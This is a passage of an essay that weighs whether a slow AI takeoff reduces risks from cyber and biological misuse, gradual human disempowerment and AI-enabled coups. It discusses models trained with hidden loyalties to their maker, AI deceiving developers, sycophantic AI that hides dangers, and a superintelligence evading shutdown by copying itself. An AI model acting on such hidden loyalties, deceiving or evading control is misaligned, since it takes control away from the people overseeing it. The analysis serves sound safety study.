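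Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, offers a good explanation for why attackers have not done more. Most criminals want easy money, and old flaws that companies never fixed still provide plenty of it. They use AI to write better scam emails and copy websites, but as of September Sanabria had seen no increase in attacks on flaws unknown to defenders. This supports the sceptics for now, but it also suggests that attackers could do more than they have so far, because Sanabria expects them to adopt AI quickly once it can do the whole job.

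The following month was worse, and a run of serious vulnerabilities in widely used software earned it the name "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes it as the point when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise, but also reads reports of overworked emergency security teams as a sign that the system was working. Both readings seem fair. Defenders were coping, but under strain, and the tools were going to keep improving for attackers and defenders alike.

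### How the pace of progress affects defenders

Takeoff speed does matter to misuse in one important way, because defences take time to build. If dangerous abilities reach open-weight models about six months after closed ones, defenders get about six months to prepare whether a full takeoff would last one year or thirty. But the faster AI improves, the more new abilities they have to prepare for in that time.

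A security fix may reach users too late even if it already exists. Firefox's developers publish the code for a fix before the update reaches users, and the difference between the old and new code gives attackers a clue to the flaw. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could use such clues to attack six recent versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. A victim only had to load a web page. Browser makers can shorten this delay, probably within months, but hospitals and water companies that run old software may need years.

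Biological defences take even longer to deploy than cyber defences. A software company can fix millions of computers at once, but a country that wants better vaccines, cleaner indoor air or earlier detection of outbreaks has to develop, pay for and build them. So it would be risky to assume that biology will follow cybersecurity, where AI might end up helping defenders more than attackers.

*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) argues that AI will speed up biology in general, and that some of the resulting knowledge will make dangerous pathogens easier to design even if every AI refuses to help directly. A superintelligent AI might eventually be able to prevent attacks with these pathogens, but the slower the takeoff, the longer people face the risk before such an AI exists. On this view, people who expect AI to improve gradually should worry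 more about biology than people who expect it to take over quickly.

The essay argues persuasively that a slow takeoff doesn't protect against biological attacks, but less persuasively that it makes them more likely overall. As one commenter objects, the essay assumes that AI speeds up dangerous research without also speeding up the work of managing the danger. Another suggests using AI for outbreak monitoring and other defences, which could gain a lot of time. A slow takeoff gives people longer to do this, if they choose to. The essay itself accepts that squeezing a century of biology into a decade would leave less time to notice each new risk and respond to it.

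A stall would help defenders more, because they could work on a fixed set of threats. The danger would not go away immediately, since existing models would keep spreading and people would keep finding better ways to use them. Software would probably become safer after some years of repairs. In biology, the result would depend on how capable AI was when progress stopped and on whether governments had built defences.

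### Are these harms serious but not catastrophic?

The computer scientist Cal Newport accepts that AI is causing harm but thinks people exaggerate how bad it could get. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he argues that AI companies have no idea how to build a superintelligence and that AI improving itself is an old idea with little technical substance. He sees the break-in at Hugging Face as typical of what people should fear in the near future, which he describes as "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

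The record of cyberattacks so far supports him. Attacks have cost a great deal of money and shut hospitals, but none has come close to causing mass death. Criminals usually want their victims to be able to pay, and spies usually want to go unnoticed. To kill very large numbers of people, an attacker would probably have to cut off electricity or water across a whole region and keep it off while engineers tried to restore it. A commenter on Newport's essay imagined food running out within weeks of such an attack. That could happen in principle, perhaps in a war between major powers, but nothing AI has done so far shows it could keep a country's power grid down for weeks. AI probably raises the low risk of such a disaster somewhat.

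Newport's essay does not discuss biological weapons, and his argument is much weaker for them because a pathogen can spread by itself after a single successful attack. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions of people without anyone designing it, so a disease can certainly cause a catastrophe. The open question is how much AI raises the chance that someone will start one. The results from Hong and colleagues suggest that AI had not raised it much by mid-2025, at least for novices.

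However, even a "modest uplift" in the odds of an attack could mean a large expected loss when so many lives are at stake. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an engineered pandemic that kills 10 million people, which is an average of 10,000 deaths a year. If AI made such a pandemic 1.4 times as likely, the average would rise by 4,000. The real starting probability could be much lower, and a result about novices in a laboratory can't simply be applied to the whole risk.

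It is harder to argue that these attacks could cause human extinction. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* holds that nobody in 2026 knows enough to make a pathogen that would kill everyone. One commenter disagrees, and guesses that even a state with a relatively modest budget, such as $100 million, could have made one for decades. If the essay is right, the existential risk from biological misuse is close to zero today and will grow as biology advances. Either way, a pandemic that killed 10 million people would be a catastrophe.

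Newport rejects the idea of superintelligence and self-improving AI more firmly than Sacks did. But unlike opponents of regulation, he calls for outside intervention, because he doesn't trust the leading companies to behave responsibly. He thinks the companies can avoid the harms by following ordinary safety rules in their research, and that AI can keep advancing while they do.

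## Could people lose control gradually, without any AI seizing it?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and government even if every AI system does roughly what its owner asks, because AI would be doing the work that used to require people. This would not require someone who means harm, as biological and cyber attacks do, or an AI with aims of its own, as an AI takeover does. Nor would it require a sudden jump in ability. Christiano's story about losing the ability to steer society ends in a similar place, but his AI systems pursue the wrong goals.

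### Why institutions have needed people

Economies, cultures and governments give most people at least some of what they want. People achieve part of this deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think these systems' dependence on human work and thought matters more, though it is less visible. Companies need workers, so they have to pay them, and the workers spend the money on things they want. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. About 60% of GDP goes to labour, a share that has stayed stable for over a century.

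Governments need people too, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Needing educated workers and motivated soldiers gave many governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and they can refuse orders.

The same dependence limits how harmful a culture can become. Destructive ideologies do spread, but those that ruin their followers tend to disappear when the followers' community fails. If AI systems could write, spread and act on ideas by themselves, an ideology could survive even after it had ruined the people who held it.

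Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved on to others. A calculator does the arithmetic, but somebody still has to know which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI eventually to choose the tasks as well as do them, better and more cheaply than people, in almost every job. Competition would then make it costly to keep people in charge, as in Critch's production web. Young people would also have less reason to train for work that AI was about to take over, which would make them easier to replace.

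People might still live well after losing control. Kulveit and colleagues compare this milder outcome to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures are marginal in the countries around them. In the worse outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. Even the milder outcome would be an existential catastrophe if people could never regain control.

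### A government that stops needing taxpayers

Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion from taxes on wages and workers' purchases and $20 billion from taxes on company profits. It loses money if it lets the schools decay or drives skilled workers abroad, and a long general strike could bankrupt it.

Over the next twenty years, AI takes over most of the work and the economy grows enormously. The government now raises $300 billion, with only $30 billion from workers and the rest from a few AI companies. Losing all the workers' taxes would now cost the government 10% of its revenue, compared with 80% before. If citizens and the AI companies disagree about who should get scarce land and electricity, the government has a strong financial reason to side with the companies.

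Elections continue, and voters might choose a party that promises everyone a generous income to replace their lost wages. Citizens would then depend on the government for money, whereas the government used to depend on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. The state has solved an economic problem, but people's welfare now depends on the state continuing to treat them well. If a later government cuts the payments, people can't go on strike, because they have no work to withhold. They can protest, but automated police would not refuse to break up the crowd.

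Losing control in one area also speeds up its loss in the others. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence governments and public attitudes, and AI companies could do the same with far more money. They would also run the systems that write much of the news and keep many people company. Voters who had come to like automation would accept more of it, making the government even more dependent on AI companies.

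*Rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue more than on taxing their citizens, are a partial precedent. *Resource Concentration and Authoritarianism*, a study from Stanford University's centre on democracy and development (CDDRL), reports a strong correlation between state control of key industries and authoritarian rule, based on preliminary statistics. This could be partly because authoritarian rulers can take over industries more easily. Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil, has remained one. So a government that doesn't need its taxpayers is under less pressure to serve them, but good institutions can survive if they are in place before the money arrives. A fully automated state, unlike an oil state, would not need human soldiers or clerks.

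### Smaller harms that add up to a collapse

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) describes another gradual route to disaster. She calls a risk *decisive* if it comes from one abrupt event, such as a superintelligence taking over. An *accumulative* risk comes from many smaller disruptions that weaken society until some trigger, perhaps one that a healthier society would have survived, causes a collapse it can't recover from.

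In her main example, set in 2040, fake videos and personalised propaganda have made sensible public debate nearly impossible. Mass surveillance has spread to democracies. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Governments can't organise a joint response, partly because people no longer trust what they are told, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

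Kasirzadeh's scenario and gradual disempowerment can both happen without a superintelligence. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, crime, abuse and faulty systems damage society, and everyone can see the collapse when it comes. Kulveit and colleagues describe a society in which AI mostly works. Crime may fall and public services may improve while people lose their say in how things are run. That requires AI that can replace people almost everywhere, whereas less capable AI could cause much of the damage Kasirzadeh describes.

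It isn't clear why the collapse Kasirzadeh describes would be permanent, since people have rebuilt after civilisations collapsed before. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, and gives Covid-19 as an example of a local crisis that soon disrupted the whole world. The pandemic does show how quickly a shock can spread, but the world recovered from it. The trigger for her collapse scenario would also have to be far worse than any cyberattack so far. Kasirzadeh makes a better case for an accumulative *catastrophic* risk, a weaker version that she also allows for.

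She also doesn't say where the critical thresholds are. Without them, it is hard to tell a society that is close to collapse from one that is coping with many problems. She wants researchers to build simulations and look for early warning signs. That seems sensible, but it hasn't yet produced a way to check the theory.

### Couldn't owners and voters tell AI to protect them?

Tom Davidson, the takeoff forecaster, gives the most detailed objection to Kulveit and colleagues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He agrees that wages would disappear, but points out that people would still own the companies. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital, who can have AI invest it for them. If AI systems earned a lot, governments could tax that income at more than 50%. Owners and politicians could also ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose power, and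 change course if it said yes.

Davidson therefore expects wealth and power to become very concentrated, but doubts that *everyone* would lose control unless AI was misaligned. He guesses that everyone losing control without misalignment is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. This is a good objection to the strongest form of the argument, but people who own almost nothing could still lose their influence without anyone deliberately seizing power.

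Ownership may also protect people less than Davidson suggests. It only has value while a state enforces it. Somebody robbed of their savings today can go back to work, but in a fully automated economy they could not. People can also own something in name without controlling it. Britain's tax office collects money in the name of a king who has almost no say in how it is spent. But English kings noticed they were losing power and fought to keep it, and one was beheaded, which supports Davidson in one respect.

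Whether people keep control depends heavily on whom AI is aligned *to*. An AI that faithfully serves a company may pursue its profits and growth, and a chief executive who asks it to put the public first may soon be replaced. Davidson doubts that the few dozen people in charge of the leading companies and governments would compete so fiercely that they all lost control. He thinks they could coordinate fairly easily, because they could see the danger coming and would have AI to help them negotiate. That may be too optimistic, because the heads of several AI companies have warned for years that AI could be disastrous while racing one another to build it.

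Davidson also tried to make the most convincing version of the argument he could. In this scenario, about twenty leading companies compete to sell AI that is slightly misaligned but doesn't seek power. Customers prefer products that flatter them and play down long-term dangers. Over time, customers come to think it's fine for AI systems to spend some of the world's resources on their own projects. People who object use less AI and start fewer companies, so they own a shrinking share of the economy. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but he doubts that AI would stay only slightly misaligned for long. Millions of AI systems would be working on alignment, and they would probably either solve the problem or turn out to be much less trustworthy than they seemed. But solving it would require companies to want AI that tells customers unwelcome truths, which customers in this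 scenario don't want to buy.

Voters could step in even if owners did not. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, argues in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) that a "permanent underclass" is not tenable in a working democracy. If AI hurt most voters financially, the government would have to respond, and dislike of AI already unites voters from both main American parties. His argument is persuasive for the next few elections. Over a longer period, it assumes that the government will still need to listen to voters, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to weaken. Barak shares some of this worry. He thinks AI could erode the checks that keep a democracy from becoming authoritarian, and that courts and legislatures have been much slower than the executive to adapt to it.

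Davidson's last objection fits the slowdown argument best. If the danger grows gradually, people can wait until they understand it better and then fix it with the help of more capable AI. That works if they still have the power to act by then. In the example of the government with $300 billion, voters could have rewritten the tax laws fairly easily in the fifth year. By the twentieth, they would have had to oppose companies that supplied 90% of the government's revenue.

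### Would people put up with it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues on sociological grounds. He finds that both assume uninterrupted technological progress. He also argues that they include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it, so people mostly watch as society slides towards disaster.

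Jedlička expects people to resist, because workers have fought new technology before. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. He expects some people to depend on the AI industry and defend it, while others who have lost their jobs or independence organise against it. He also thinks people are unlikely to lose influence in the same way everywhere, because the European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese government controls its companies more tightly.

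The resistance might start before the technology arrives, because expectations can change events. A rumour that a bank is failing can cause a run that makes it fail. A prediction can also defeat itself, if people who expect AI to make them powerless organise in time to prevent it. Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for a large social upheaval caused by people's expectations about AI, possibly before AI is very advanced.

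This is a real gap, particularly in Kulveit and colleagues' account, which mainly deals with revolt by suggesting that an automated security force could prevent it. But Jedlička is a little unfair to both accounts. Kulveit and colleagues believe that people can still intervene, and suggest ways to do it. Kasirzadeh's diagram of a society in decline includes partial recoveries. Assuming continued progress is not a mistake in an argument about what would happen *if* AI became able to replace people, but it means the risk is only as likely as that progress.

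Resistance can also fail. The loom-breakers lost, and Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. The Hollywood writers won limits on the use of AI, but they had leverage because the studios still needed their scripts. Protest is therefore most likely to work early, while employers and governments still depend on the people protesting. Jedlička concedes that events could unfold as the gradual accounts describe for a long time before a sudden revolt interrupted them, and by then the protesters might have much less leverage.

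### What researchers have measured

No one has yet tested the claim about whole societies. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that gradual disempowerment still lacks a clear formal definition, and warns that people might not notice the loss of control until they had already given up their authority. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of GDP, the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, and how complicated laws have become.

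Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, counts gradual loss of control among six catastrophic risks, but notes that the leading AI companies typically test for weapons, cyberattacks and *sudden* loss of control. Testing a single model is unlikely to reveal a danger that comes from millions of people and companies relying on AI at once.

The nearest thing to a test is a study of individuals, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. It looked for conversations that could give people false beliefs, replace their moral judgements with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a risk of seriously distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Problems were more frequent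 when people discussed relationships or their health. Some people asked Claude 50 to 100 times in one conversation what to write to a romantic partner, and seemed to send its answers almost unchanged. Others said things like "it wasn't me" when they regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted.

Among conversations that people chose to rate, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the kind of person who leaves ratings may have changed. People also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Davidson expects human customers to keep AI culture healthy, because people whom AI exploits will visibly do badly and others will avoid copying them. That could still happen over several years, but in the short term customers seem to reward some of the behaviour that weakens their own judgement, and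 companies use such ratings to train their models.

These findings are far from showing that humanity is losing control. Someone who lets Claude write their love letters can still vote and earn a living. Sharma and colleagues suggest one possible connection, that people who work with AI will outcompete people who don't. If their work then reflects the AI's judgement more than their own, human influence could decline before many jobs disappear. The study doesn't test this idea, and two of its authors also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

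### How a slow takeoff or a stall would change the risk

Even in a slow takeoff, companies and governments would eventually be tempted to do without people. Society would have longer to adapt, but a gradual loss of human control would also have more time to happen. In a takeoff lasting a few months, other dangers would probably come first.

Sacks's observations from August 2025 offer little reassurance about a gradual loss of control. Close competition between AI companies is one of the forces that would push people out of decisions. He was right that people still had to set the goals and check the output, and institutions will need people as long as that remains true. The concern is what happens once people are no longer needed for those tasks.

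Rising wages would not rule out a gradual loss of control either. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model, based on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which AI steadily takes over tasks until none are left for people. Wages rise at first, then collapse before the last tasks are automated. Workers could have several very good years and reasonably conclude that the warnings were wrong.

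A real stall would make a much bigger difference. If AI permanently stopped improving while a large share of the work still needed people, companies would have to keep paying them and governments would still depend on their taxes. In the wage model, workers might even end up better off than before. Businesses would keep adopting existing AI for years, so some people would still lose influence, but probably far from everyone. A stall would do less to reduce the harms in Kasirzadeh's example, because criminals and governments can already use AI for propaganda, surveillance and cyberattacks.

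## Could a few people seize power with AI without an intelligence explosion?

Tom Davidson doubts that everyone would gradually lose control of society, but he worries that a small group could take control on purpose. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report he wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how this could happen. Davidson explained their argument in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an AXRP podcast interview released two days before Sacks's post.

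Davidson is more worried about what he calls executive coups than about military coups, which are very rare in established democracies. In an executive coup, a head of state weakens the courts and the legislature until nothing limits their power. Davidson's example is Venezuela, which was a democracy for decades but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020.

Three things could help people carry out a coup: AI systems that openly obey one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest models. Takeoff speed matters much more for some of these than for others.

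### Why coups need cooperation

Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that a military coup succeeds when soldiers come to expect it to succeed. Few soldiers want to fight their colleagues, so most will side with whoever seems to be winning. The plotters therefore capture a radio station, announce that the army is behind them, and hope nobody contradicts them. Support from a tenth of the army can be enough if the rest don't know what their colleagues think.

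Plotters also need cooperation after they seize power. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed back power, because it could not run the country without the rest of society. In the United States, a president who wanted the army's help with a coup would have to ask people who are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be too.

### AI that obeys one leader

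AI could let a leader use force without soldiers' cooperation. In Davidson's main example, tension with China leads the United States to automate its armed forces quickly. The president says that military AI should follow the commander-in-chief's orders, as drones always have. Critics point out that this would make a coup easy, but the president has enough support to override them. Later, when protesters gather, the president can order machines to clear the streets without needing any soldier to agree. Davidson thinks such a robot army would violate the spirit of the Constitution, but he isn't confident that the text forbids it.

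A few people could seize power with AI if it became good enough to do the work of soldiers and officials, and governments adopted it. This could take decades, so a fast takeoff isn't necessary. The AI also wouldn't have to be brilliant at strategy, because the plan is obvious.

The danger would grow as AI replaced soldiers, and a leader could gain a great deal of freedom to act well before the last human soldier left. Suppose an illegal order needs twenty officers to carry it out, and each has an 85% chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is about 4%. If obedient AI replaces fifteen of them, it rises to about 44%. These figures are only an illustration, because real officers watch one another, as Singh's book emphasises, so their decisions aren't independent.

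Making AI safer in the usual sense would not help much, because this leader needs an AI that reliably does what its owner wants. Misaligned AI would not necessarily prevent a coup either. A leader who wrongly believed the AI was loyal might still use it to seize power, and then lose that power to it.

A stall in AI progress would help much more, because no army can yet replace most of its soldiers with machines. Davidson thinks the risk is greatest in countries that are already fairly autocratic, such as China and Russia, where the leader has completed at least half the steps to seizing power.

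### Hidden loyalties

The head of an AI company can't openly demand the army's obedience. To seize power, they would have to train a model that secretly serves them, then get governments to use it widely, including to design and run weapons. This would be like a weapons manufacturer building fighter planes that take orders from the manufacturer.

Davidson thinks it would be very hard to hide such a loyalty in a model today. Employees might notice the training data or run an unexpected test. Even if the model passed every test at release, somebody with a copy might discover the loyalty five years later using a new method. Armed forces also use hundreds of specialised systems, so the company's general-purpose model would have to insert a weakness into many of them without the military's reviewers noticing.

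None of this strictly requires a fast takeoff, but one would help the plotters. In a slow takeoff, inspectors have years to develop better tests and apply them to older models. Davidson suspects that even during an intelligence explosion, a company's AI might spend most of that time advising the company that it would probably get caught. But he expects deliberate hidden loyalties to become possible before AI systems can deceive their developers on their own initiative, because a whole team can teach a model to pass particular tests.

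### Exclusive access to the strongest models

A fast takeoff increases the power of exclusive access the most, because a lead of a few months then gives a much larger advantage. The group that controls the best model could outplan all its opponents or use automated factories to build weapons that nobody else has. In a slow takeoff, the same lead may only give the group slightly better advice.

Davidson is much less sure that exclusive access would be enough by itself. He thinks the group would mostly use its advantage to get loyal AI into the army and the government. The argument that the group could seize power outright using secret factories relies on strong claims about what a superintelligent AI could invent, so it is a good deal weaker without a fast takeoff.

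Davidson ranks AI-enabled coups as the second most important danger from AI, behind a takeover by AI itself and ahead of biological and cyber misuse, though he says he hasn't compared them in depth. He reasons that hardly anyone wants to kill everybody, but many people want more power, and some of them will control advanced AI. A new regime might also last much longer than earlier dictatorships if it no longer needed human supporters. If the regime controlled only one country, people elsewhere could still shape the future, so a coup would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe.

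### Sacks's own worry about power

Sacks has a similar worry. In the August 2025 post, which Marginal Revolution reproduces, he wrote that the most likely dystopia was "a marriage of corporate and state power". He compared it to the Twitter Files, internal documents that he thinks show a company's safety rules turning into government censorship. The Western Journal's *Trump Tech Czar Says AI's Danger More Like Orwell's '1984' Than 'Terminator'* describes a podcast interview in which he warned of "Orwellian AI" that lies to people and rewrites history to suit whoever is in power.

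The danger Sacks considers *most* likely comes from people using obedient AI, and it requires neither a runaway AI nor a sudden jump in ability. So he cannot also hold that there is no serious risk without a fast takeoff. He could fairly reply that some censorship is not catastrophic, but *1984* is about a regime that intends to rule forever.

However, Sacks does not conclude that governments should regulate AI more, because he fears that safety rules would become a tool for control. He thinks competition is the better protection. In September 2026 he was still dismissing fears about AI as "a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

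### The case for a balance of power

Srinivasan, the entrepreneur Sacks quoted, calls the balance of power he expects "polytheistic AI", according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Balaji Srinivasan on Polytheistic AI, Human-AI Symbiosis, and Prospects for AI Control*. The term likens a world with many powerful AIs to a religion with many gods.

This is a strong answer to several of Davidson's scenarios. If five companies have similar models, none of them has exclusive access. An opposition party, a newspaper or a court can use AI that is about as good as the president's to work out what the president is planning. A company that builds a hidden loyalty into its model controls only the systems that run on that model, and Davidson agrees that a company coup looks much less feasible if a rival's AI runs half the military. He also says that one reason arms manufacturers don't stage coups is that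 there are several of them and they would all have to conspire.

Open models strengthen the argument, because nobody can take them away from a leader's opponents. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reports that in July 2026 Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg presented widely available AI as a safeguard against control by a few companies and governments. By then the open-weight model Kimi K3 roughly matched the leading closed models. Open models also make misuse easier, but someone could reasonably accept more cybercrime to reduce the chance of dictatorship.

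### Can a modest lead still be decisive?

The balance might not last if one project could get far enough ahead. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on AI 2027, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that this could happen even in a slow takeoff. He assumed that progress would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. He thought that a country thirty years ahead of everyone else in the industrial era could have conquered the world. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he guessed that the Germany of 1939 would probably have beaten the whole world of 1910. At 10 to 100 times that speed, a lead of between three years and about four months should be enough.

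Leads of that size are fairly common in technology. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still took four years to catch up. A leading AI project could use everybody else's published discoveries while keeping its own secret. Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30% chance that some project would be *able* to take over the world in this kind of takeoff.

Kokotajlo later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that his original argument was wrong because it confused a lead in discoveries with a lead in time. Suppose the world makes 30 important discoveries a year and one project has 90 secret ones, which is a three-year lead. If progress then speeds up tenfold, to 300 discoveries a year, those 90 secrets are worth less than four months. By Kokotajlo's reckoning, a decisive lead at that pace is three years, or 900 discoveries, so the project would need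 ten times as many secrets.

The correction helps Sacks, because when most progress comes from discoveries that everyone can use, faster progress tends to shrink the leader's head start. Kokotajlo still thought a decisive lead was possible if, for example, one company did about 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Paul Christiano thought a company was unlikely to get that far ahead, but agreed that a major country might.

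Kokotajlo's best remaining point is that a company could gain control of a government without defeating it in a war. It could use lobbying, activism and some dirty tricks, since small groups have often taken over large organisations from within. Seizing power would be even easier for someone who already runs the government, and competition between AI companies may do little to stop them.

### A government that can buy from everyone

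Competition works well against the censorship Sacks describes. If one chatbot starts rewriting history, people can switch to another, so a government has to pressure every popular company. Competition works much less well against an automated army, because citizens can't switch armies. The government chooses the supplier and needs only one that will do what it wants. Davidson notes that rivals can't install their own AI on robots the government owns, however good that AI is.

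In July 2025, the month before Sacks's post, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, as Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, directed his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), he gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. Anthropic refused, and within days he declared Claude a risk to the military's supply chain.

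The Pentagon then replaced Anthropic with its competitors. Emil Michael, a senior official, told Vincent (2026) that about 90% of the classified work had moved by September (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said it had been a mistake to rely on one model and that the Pentagon now wanted several, because the leading model kept changing. Sacks had cited this constant overtaking as a reason for reassurance, but it also made it easier for the Pentagon to work around one company's refusal.

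The companies do have some influence. Biddle's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected the phrase and that the final contract leaves it out. The Pentagon's lawyer confirmed that the document was the final version, then withdrew the confirmation. But even if all the American companies refused a demand, a government could run an open-weight model without anyone's permission.

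In this dispute, the Pentagon was asking for *lawful* uses, not attempting a coup. There is a good democratic argument that elected governments, rather than companies, should decide how an army fights. An army also has a legitimate reason to want AI that won't stop working during an operation. The case only shows that one supplier's refusal does little to limit a government that can turn to others. That would matter far more if a government wanted AI for something illegal and found a supplier willing to call it lawful.

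So far, courts have done more than competitors to limit what the government can do to a company that refuses, but the courts disagree. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views. Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026) points out that the ruling still lets the Pentagon choose another supplier. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate blacklisting under a different law, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant one. But a president who wants to defy a court ruling currently needs willing officials and soldiers, and obedient AI could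 replace them.

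## How much safer is a slow takeoff?

A slow takeoff would reduce several of these dangers but would not remove any of them. The best version of the slowdown argument therefore claims only that people will have time to deal with problems as they come up if AI improves gradually, not that there is little to worry about without a rapid takeoff. Many safety researchers accept part of this version.

### The case that slower is safer

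In a slow takeoff, AI should cause many small accidents before it can cause a catastrophe. Companies that sell faulty systems will face lawsuits, and companies that use them will lose money, so both have a reason to pay for safety. Accidents also make voters demand rules. As Garfinkel argued, people should see minor cases of AI deception before disastrous ones. Safety researchers will be able to experiment on systems much like the ones they have to make safe, which nobody could do twenty years ago.

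People also make better decisions when they have longer to think. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine that the century after 1925 had happened ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have chosen a course "filled with far more risks".

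A related argument is that a superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only if people passed up several chances to stop it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the "checkpoints" argument and reconstruct it from articles and interviews. People would have to build the AI, give up control of the energy and chips it needs, automate the whole economy, let the AI get hold of weapons of mass destruction, and fail to switch it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer was "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to wipe them out and turn the computers off. By 2023, though, he was himself warning that AI posed an existential risk, mainly through misuse.

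Swoboda and colleagues think that the later checkpoints offer little protection, because a superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, break into military networks and keep copies of itself in many places. This nearly follows from their definition of a superintelligence as far better than people at almost everything, including planning and persuasion. Their argument doesn't count against the main attraction of a slow takeoff, which is a long period when AI is very useful but people can still switch it off.

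Their objection to the earliest checkpoint, the decision whether to build a superintelligence at all, is stronger. To stop in time, people would have to recognise that the next system was dangerous and then agree not to build it. New abilities often appear unexpectedly, and developers still understand little about how their models work. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading AI company joined it. Companies might still respond to a disaster, since the models of 2023 were much less obviously dangerous. But they turned down a short pause when they had relatively little money at stake, and a later pause would cost them far more.

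The checkpoints argument shows at most that people *could* prevent a catastrophe. For the risk to be small, they also have to be very likely to do it.

### A plan to spread takeoff over a decade

Safety advocates agree that speed matters. Ryan Greenblatt considered takeoff speed much more important to argue about than timelines. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a plan whose main purpose is to slow takeoff. It describes what the group thinks governments should do, and is not a forecast. In its scenario, the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, says in Axios' *First look* that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

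Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, explains how the deal would work. The two countries would track down nearly all the world's advanced chips and move them to data centres that each side could inspect. They would then let AI improve at the same controlled rate in both countries. In the mid-2030s they would pause at about the level of the best human experts, because they could probably keep AI at that level confined even if it was misaligned. They would use vast numbers of these systems to work on alignment, and would continue only when they were confident of the results.

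In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the plan's writers, explains why this would take years. Developers can't rely on tests to reveal hidden aims, and they will probably have to stop several times between now and superintelligence, sometimes to start again with a different design. He thinks even a decade would probably be too short for human researchers alone, but he finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, could solve the problem in a few years.

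Like Davidson, he expects a slower takeoff to make it harder for a few people to seize power, because a lead of a few months would matter much less.

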